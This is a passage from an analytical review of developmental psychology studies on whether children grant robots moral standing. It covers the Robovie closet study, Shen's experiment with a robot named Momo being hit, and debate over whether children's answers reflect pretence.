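When a reason contains both an affirmation and a negation in the same category, coders record only the affirmation. In the manual's example, a child says that Robovie can talk but can't communicate, and coders record "he can talk". Recording both would not change who passes the moral test, because a child needs only one qualifying reason. But omitting the negations removes children's doubts from the record, so a tally of their reasons will make them look more confident about Robovie than they were. In the essences category, the rule can have the opposite effect, because an affirmation there may be that Robovie is a machine.

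The category of material welfare is the most questionable. It is supposed to cover concern for Robovie's own material welfare, but its definition also includes "material value". In one of its two examples, a child said that the aliens shouldn't crush Robovie if it was the only thing left of our civilization, because it was "too valuable". That is a reason to preserve any relic, such as a vase, and counting it as concern for Robovie's welfare raises the number of moral reasons. This answer did not affect the 31%, which is based only on the reasons children gave about the closet, but a similar answer about the closet could have.

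Other rules lower the totals instead. If a child worries about breaking Robovie and it is unclear whether the harm is to Robovie or to its owner, coders must mark the reason as uncodable. This guards against the confusion that the material-welfare category invites, but it also excludes reasons from some children who were concerned for Robovie itself. Scoring undecided and missing answers as zero also lowers the totals.

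### Insulting a virtual agent

Whether to require a moral reason at all is a much larger choice. Freier (2008), in *Children attribute moral standing to a personified agent*, studied 60 children aged eight and nine. As Shen describes the study, each child played tic-tac-toe with an animated character on a screen and then watched a researcher play. The researcher called the character stupid for making a poor move, and the character replied that the insult had hurt its feelings and that it deserved respect. Ninety per cent of the children judged that the insult violated a moral obligation.

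That figure is far higher than the 31% for Robovie, but the two aren't directly comparable because Freier counted children as seeing a moral violation from their evaluations alone, without requiring a moral reason. A child who thought it rude to call anything stupid could have been counted.

The looser scoring accounts for at most 16 of the 59 percentage points between the two studies. Without the requirement for a moral reason, a child in the Robovie study would still have had to object both to the closet and to the practice in New Guinea. Only 47% objected to the practice in New Guinea, according to the published figures, so no more than 47% could have passed. Age doesn't explain the rest of the gap, even though the Robovie study included teenagers, because the figure for New Guinea was also 47% among the nine-year-olds.

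The remaining gap of at least 43 points must come from other differences between the studies. Shen notes that the character looked more human than Robovie and that the two worded their moral claims differently. The acts also differed. An experimenter may have a practical reason to put a robot away before an interview, but it is hard to think of a good reason to call someone stupid over a game.

Freier also found that children were significantly more likely to see a moral violation when the character could express harm and claim rights for itself. Robovie protested in front of every child, so the closet study cannot show how many of the 28 children who passed would still have passed if Robovie had gone into the closet quietly.

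## Do the answers show what people believe about robots?

A child who says that the closet was unfair to Robovie might be speaking the way a playgoer speaks about a character. Suppose an interviewer asks someone leaving a performance of *Hamlet* whether it was all right for Hamlet to stab Polonius. The playgoer says no, adds that it would be no better in a country where people stab each other all the time, and explains that the stabbing killed an old man. This answer meets all three of Kahn's criteria, but the playgoer doesn't believe that anyone died.

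### Robots as characters

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, made a version of this objection in a 2008 keynote address. He argued, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, that people have plenty of practice dealing with characters as well as with other people. They become involved in the lives of characters in plays without mistaking them for real lives, and in his view they engage in the same sort of pretence with robots.

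Clark and Fischer (2023) worked the idea out in detail in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. They argue that people can see a robot as raw machinery, as a depiction, and as the character it depicts. The same goes for a ventriloquist's dummy. When the dummy Charlie McCarthy asked Candice Bergen to go dancing, she accepted, even though she knew her father was operating the dummy.

People switch between these views quickly. In one of Clark and Fischer's examples, a serving robot named Smooth brought water to three Danes and said "Cheers!" in English. One of them raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, then turned to her friends and spoke Danish, which would have been rude in front of a person. Her friends never played along. Strong feelings also don't show that someone takes a character to be real. About 20% of 150 female students cried when they watched a clip from the film *Steel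 Magnolias* in which a mother talks about her daughter's death.

The theory could explain why most of the children agreed that stopping Robovie's turn was unfair, but few denied that a person could own the robot. Perhaps they thought of the character when the interviewer asked about the game, and of the machine when the interviewer asked about ownership. Far more children objected when the interviewer asked about a story in which aliens sold Robovie.

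Kahn and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that the children were pretending. One is that the children largely kept to their views through an hour-long session, even when the interviewer challenged them to explain their reasons more clearly. The length of the session is weak evidence, since people stay absorbed in a play for longer than that. The challenges are only slightly better evidence, because they gave a child a chance to stop pretending, but a child could also explain an answer within the pretense, as the playgoer did.

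Another reason to think the answers show what the children believed is that their behaviour matched what they said. They talked with Robovie, helped it and hugged it, and most of them later said it could be their friend. But people also chat with the actress who plays Snow White at Disneyland without believing she is Snow White, so Clark would expect the children's behaviour to match their answers even if those answers didn't show what they believed about the robot.

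The remaining reason is an experiment by Rachel Severson, one of Kahn's co-authors, who asked children directly whether they were pretending.

### Asking about pretence

For her 2010 dissertation, Severson interviewed 52 children, aged seven and ten, about a robot dinosaur called Pleo and about a dog, a stuffed animal, a tree and a computer. When a child said that one of these had some capacity, she asked whether the child had to pretend that it did.

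Two accounts of the result conflict. According to Kahn and colleagues, the question exposed pretence about the other entities, such as the stuffed animal, but not about Pleo. According to Shen, children reported pretending about as often for the stuffed animal as for everything else. Shen adds that this surprised Severson, who concluded that the method had probably failed to capture children's tendency to pretend. The disagreement is strange, because Severson and Shen both co-wrote the Robovie article. Shen's account is probably more reliable, because it is later and more detailed, and it weakens an argument that her own supervisor had relied on.

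If Shen is right, the experiment does much less to rule out pretence about Pleo. A question that reveals no special pretence about a stuffed animal may be unable to reveal it at all. But the children also credited the stuffed animal with very little, so they had little to pretend about. Children often play with stuffed animals as though they were alive, yet these children seem to have stopped pretending when an interviewer asked what the animal could do. On average, 60% of them said that Pleo had psychological capacities, and they may well have meant that just as literally.

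In *On depicting social agents*, a reply to their critics, Clark and Fischer (2023) argue that people often credit gadgets with minds only as a metaphor. They predict that people would say no if an interviewer asked whether a hugging pillow "really or actually or literally" had a mind of its own. The Robovie interview included a question of this kind, about whether the robot really felt hurt and scared. But the published figure of 60% comes from the plainer question of whether Robovie has feelings, so it doesn't test the prediction.

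Severson and Carlson still treated the matter as open in *Behaving as or behaving as if?* (2010), published in the year of Severson's dissertation. About two-thirds of children between three and seven engage in imaginary play, so pretence is an obvious possible explanation, but a robot comes with a personality built in, which leaves a child less to invent. They also cite evidence that about a third of nine-year-olds report having imaginary companions, but only 9% of twelve-year-olds do. If that kind of play explained the Robovie answers, the twelve-year-olds should have scored lower on the moral scale than the nine-year-olds, and they did not. This is evidence against ordinary childhood make-believe as the explanation, but not against Clark's view, since Clark's examples of pretence include adults at the theatre.

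Children's play provides another kind of evidence. Barker, Severson and Lindner (2018), in *Children's Understanding of Robots*, let 90 children, aged five, seven and nine, play with Pleo and with a stuffed animal puppet. The children spent 39% of their time with the puppet in pretend play, mostly bringing it to life. They spent only 7% of their time with Pleo in pretend play, and 23% trying to get it to respond. Barker and colleagues conclude that the children were not simply pretending with the robot. However, a child has little need to bring to life a robot that already moves by itself, and on Clark's view a child who tries to get Pleo to respond may be playing with the character.

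In interviews from the same study, children granted Pleo more moral standing than the puppet, but they granted the puppet a fairly high level too. This is more awkward for Kahn, because if the children were pretending about the puppet, as Barker and colleagues suggest, then pretence can produce moral answers in an interview.

Sweezy (2025), in *Make-Believe and Machine Minds*, asked 45 children aged three to five about the mental states of a child, a robot or a doll, then asked again after offering a prize for saying what they actually believed. If the children had been pretending, they should have credited the robot with less the second time. They did not, and children who already understood that other people can hold false beliefs credited all three with more. This is some evidence against pretence, but the groups were small, and the questions were about minds, not moral standing.

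Kahn and colleagues concede that a subtler pretence would be hard to detect, such as that of a minister who preaches every Sunday about a loving God while privately doubting that God exists. The problem with Clark's theory is that it fits almost anything people do. Under the theory, people who greet a robot are engaging with the character, and those who ignore it are declining to. Clark and Fischer report that 97% of the children returned Robovie's greeting, 78% of visitors to a Danish concert hall returned Smooth's, and 40% of people in a laboratory returned the greeting of a robotic wheelchair. The theory is consistent with all three figures but did not predict any of them.

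### The people in the next room

Two people in an adjacent room controlled what Robovie said and did. Kahn and colleagues wanted a robot that could do more than the robots of the time, and they wanted every child to have virtually the same session. To check whether the children suspected this, the interviewer ended by mentioning another child who thought that a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, and asked whether that child was right. Most of the children (81%) said no.

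Kahn and colleagues call this a stringent check because the question leads a child towards agreeing. But the children were also under pressure to disagree, since they had just spent most of an hour discussing Robovie's feelings and rights, and agreeing might have meant taking back much of what they had said.

Shen argued in print that, even if the children were convinced, no robot in 2015 could hold such a conversation unaided. The study therefore could not show how children regarded the robots they might actually own. This is a limit on the findings more than a flaw in the study, since Kahn and colleagues wanted to learn about future robots.

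Clark and Fischer similarly write that a hidden operator literally turns a robot into a ventriloquist's dummy. When Robovie responded sensibly to something a child said, a person in the next room had understood the child. Some of the mind that children saw in Robovie was therefore the operator's.

Another problem, which is this report's analysis and not published criticism, is that the children may have borrowed their reasons from Robovie's scripted protest. If so, they should have appealed to fairness and welfare more often for Robovie than for the imagined person in the closet, who had said nothing. Kahn and colleagues report that they did so for fairness (35% for Robovie and 10% for the person) but not for welfare (50% and 55%).

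Some children may have mentioned fairness because of Robovie's complaint, although they had also seen it lose its turn. The complaint is less likely to explain why children mentioned welfare, since they did so slightly more often for a person who had never complained than for Robovie.

### Hitting a shop-bought robot

For her own experiment, Shen used RoboMe, a WowWee robot that children could buy. It was about 12 inches tall and had an iPhone for a face. It ran on its own software, with no hidden operator. Shen gave it a synthetic voice and called it Momo. Half of the 120 participants met Momo as a robot, and the other half met the same software on a phone in a stand. Each half had 30 children aged 8 to 9 and 30 adolescents aged 14 to 15.

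Momo was much less impressive than Robovie. In about eight minutes it introduced itself, described its hobbies, played some music, told a fart joke and returned a compliment. Shen also made sure each participant saw it fail to answer properly at least twice. Then an assistant came in to fetch a book, stopped to chat, and asked Momo, "How are you?" Momo replied with its age. After five failed attempts the assistant said, "This is frustrating!", hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo looked dazed and said it had lost some data.

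Shen asked about hitting because she thought the closet was too weak a test. In a pilot study with nine participants, eight thought there was a moral obligation not to hit a person, and six thought the same about the robot.

In the main study, Shen asked participants whether it was all right to hit Momo and why. She also asked whether it would be all right in Comoros if people there hit such robots when they got frustrated. She then asked the same questions about a human, a pet and a basic mobile phone. The table shows how many participants met all the criteria for Momo.

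| Age | Robot | Same software on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 93% | 47% |
| 14 to 15 | 43% | 17% |

Both figures for the robot are higher than the 31% for Robovie, although Momo was a far cruder machine. Children evidently do not need fluent conversation or a plea for fairness to object on a robot's behalf. Momo did report losing data, which told them that the blow had done damage, but it never claimed that anyone had wronged it.

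In both age groups, the robot did much better than the phone. Shen had expected this from research with adults. In one study she cites, Seo and colleagues had people play Sudoku with a small humanoid robot or with a simulation of it, and then a researcher erased its memory. People reported more empathy for the physical robot. In Shen's experiment, however, the harm differed as well as the body, because a book that hits the robot's head hits Momo, but one that hits the phone arguably hits only the phone. The robot had also danced and shaken the participant's hand, which the phone could not do.

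The study has other limits. Speech recognition worked better for some participants than for others, and the researcher sometimes had to ask Momo a question for them. Every participant answered about Momo first, right after seeing the blow, and only imagined the blows to the human, the pet and the phone. The sample was mostly white and wealthy. At least 60% of the families in each age group earned more than $100,000 a year, in a county where the median was about $72,000.

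### Programmed feelings

One participant said that Momo "has feelings like programmed into it". Shen calls this kind of reason *artificial emotion* and counted it as moral. She did the same with plainer appeals to emotion, such as the remark that pets feel emotions too.

Her argument starts from interviews about people. If a child says that it is wrong to hit Tommy because Tommy has feelings, coders usually treat this as concern for Tommy's welfare, even though the child never says that hitting would hurt those feelings. Coders can safely infer that step because almost everyone agrees that people have emotions. It would be inconsistent not to make the same inference when a child reasons this way about a robot.

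But the missing step is less obvious for a robot. A child who mentions programmed feelings may be explaining why Momo matters or noting that its feelings are only a display. Shen's definition includes both cases because it covers a capacity to "exhibit and/or have emotions through artificial means".

Without the two added categories, 53% of participants met the criteria for the robot. Even this stricter figure isn't directly comparable with Robovie's 31%, because Kahn and colleagues counted at least one appeal to Robovie's feelings as a concern for its welfare, the acts in the two studies differed, and Shen accepted a wider range of other moral reasons.

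Kahn and Clark would probably interpret the remark about programmed feelings differently. Kahn and colleagues have suggested that robots are becoming a new ontological category, a basic kind of thing that is neither alive nor a mere object. Clark and Fischer say no one needs such a category. On their view, the participant may just have described the character and the machine in the same sentence.

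Shen found that answers about hitting, owning and experimenting on Momo formed a largely different pattern from those about the human, the pet and the phone. This fits Kahn's suggestion but supports it only weakly, because a tree or a famous painting would probably have its own pattern too.

### Age and the robot's middle place

Severson and Carlson set a harder test for a new category, which is that children's regard for robots should not simply disappear as they grow up. Most of the evidence shows at least a decline. Shen reports that in the study comparing AIBO with a live dog, the share of children who granted AIBO moral standing fell from 86% at ages 7 to 9 to 76% at ages 10 to 12 and 64% at ages 13 to 15. Severson and Carlson note, however, that answers about destroying AIBO did not vary significantly with age.

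Severson's Pleo study, which also included 26 adults, had the lowest figure. By the standard of moral obligation, 42% of seven-year-olds and 52% of ten-year-olds objected to hitting Pleo, but only 12% of adults did.

Adults may still feel something when a robot is mistreated, though. Clark and Fischer describe an experiment in which adults watched a video of someone punching and choking Pleo and banging its head on a table. They were more physiologically aroused and reported more pity for the robot than people who watched someone stroke it. Clark and Fischer take the pity to be for the character. Whether or not they are right, an adult could be upset by the video and still tell an interviewer that nobody has a moral obligation to a toy dinosaur.

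The studies also tend to place robots between living things and ordinary objects. AIBO came below the live dog, Pleo mostly fell between a dog and a stuffed animal, and Robovie fell between a person and a broom. The preschoolers who gave AIBO and a stuffed dog almost the same moral standing are an exception. Friedman and Tasimi (2023), in *The second-order problem of other minds*, suggest that people may see robots as real agents with fewer capacities and moral rights than humans, an explanation that requires neither pretence nor a new category.

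But a group can produce a middling percentage even if none of its members holds a middling view. Half may think of Robovie as a person and the other half as a broom. Something like this may have happened among the fifteen-year-olds, about half of whom scored very low on Robovie's moral scale while the rest averaged 9.7 out of 14. Shen also had each participant rate the seriousness of hitting Momo, a human, a pet and a phone from 1 to 9, which is a better way to find out whether individuals place a robot in the middle.

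The decline with age may also have occurred either because children lose their regard for robots as they grow up or because the adults had grown up without such robots. Severson raised the second possibility, suggesting that children who grow up with robots might keep their view of them into adulthood. The ten-year-olds who objected to hitting Pleo are now at least 26, so researchers could interview them again to see whether their views have changed.
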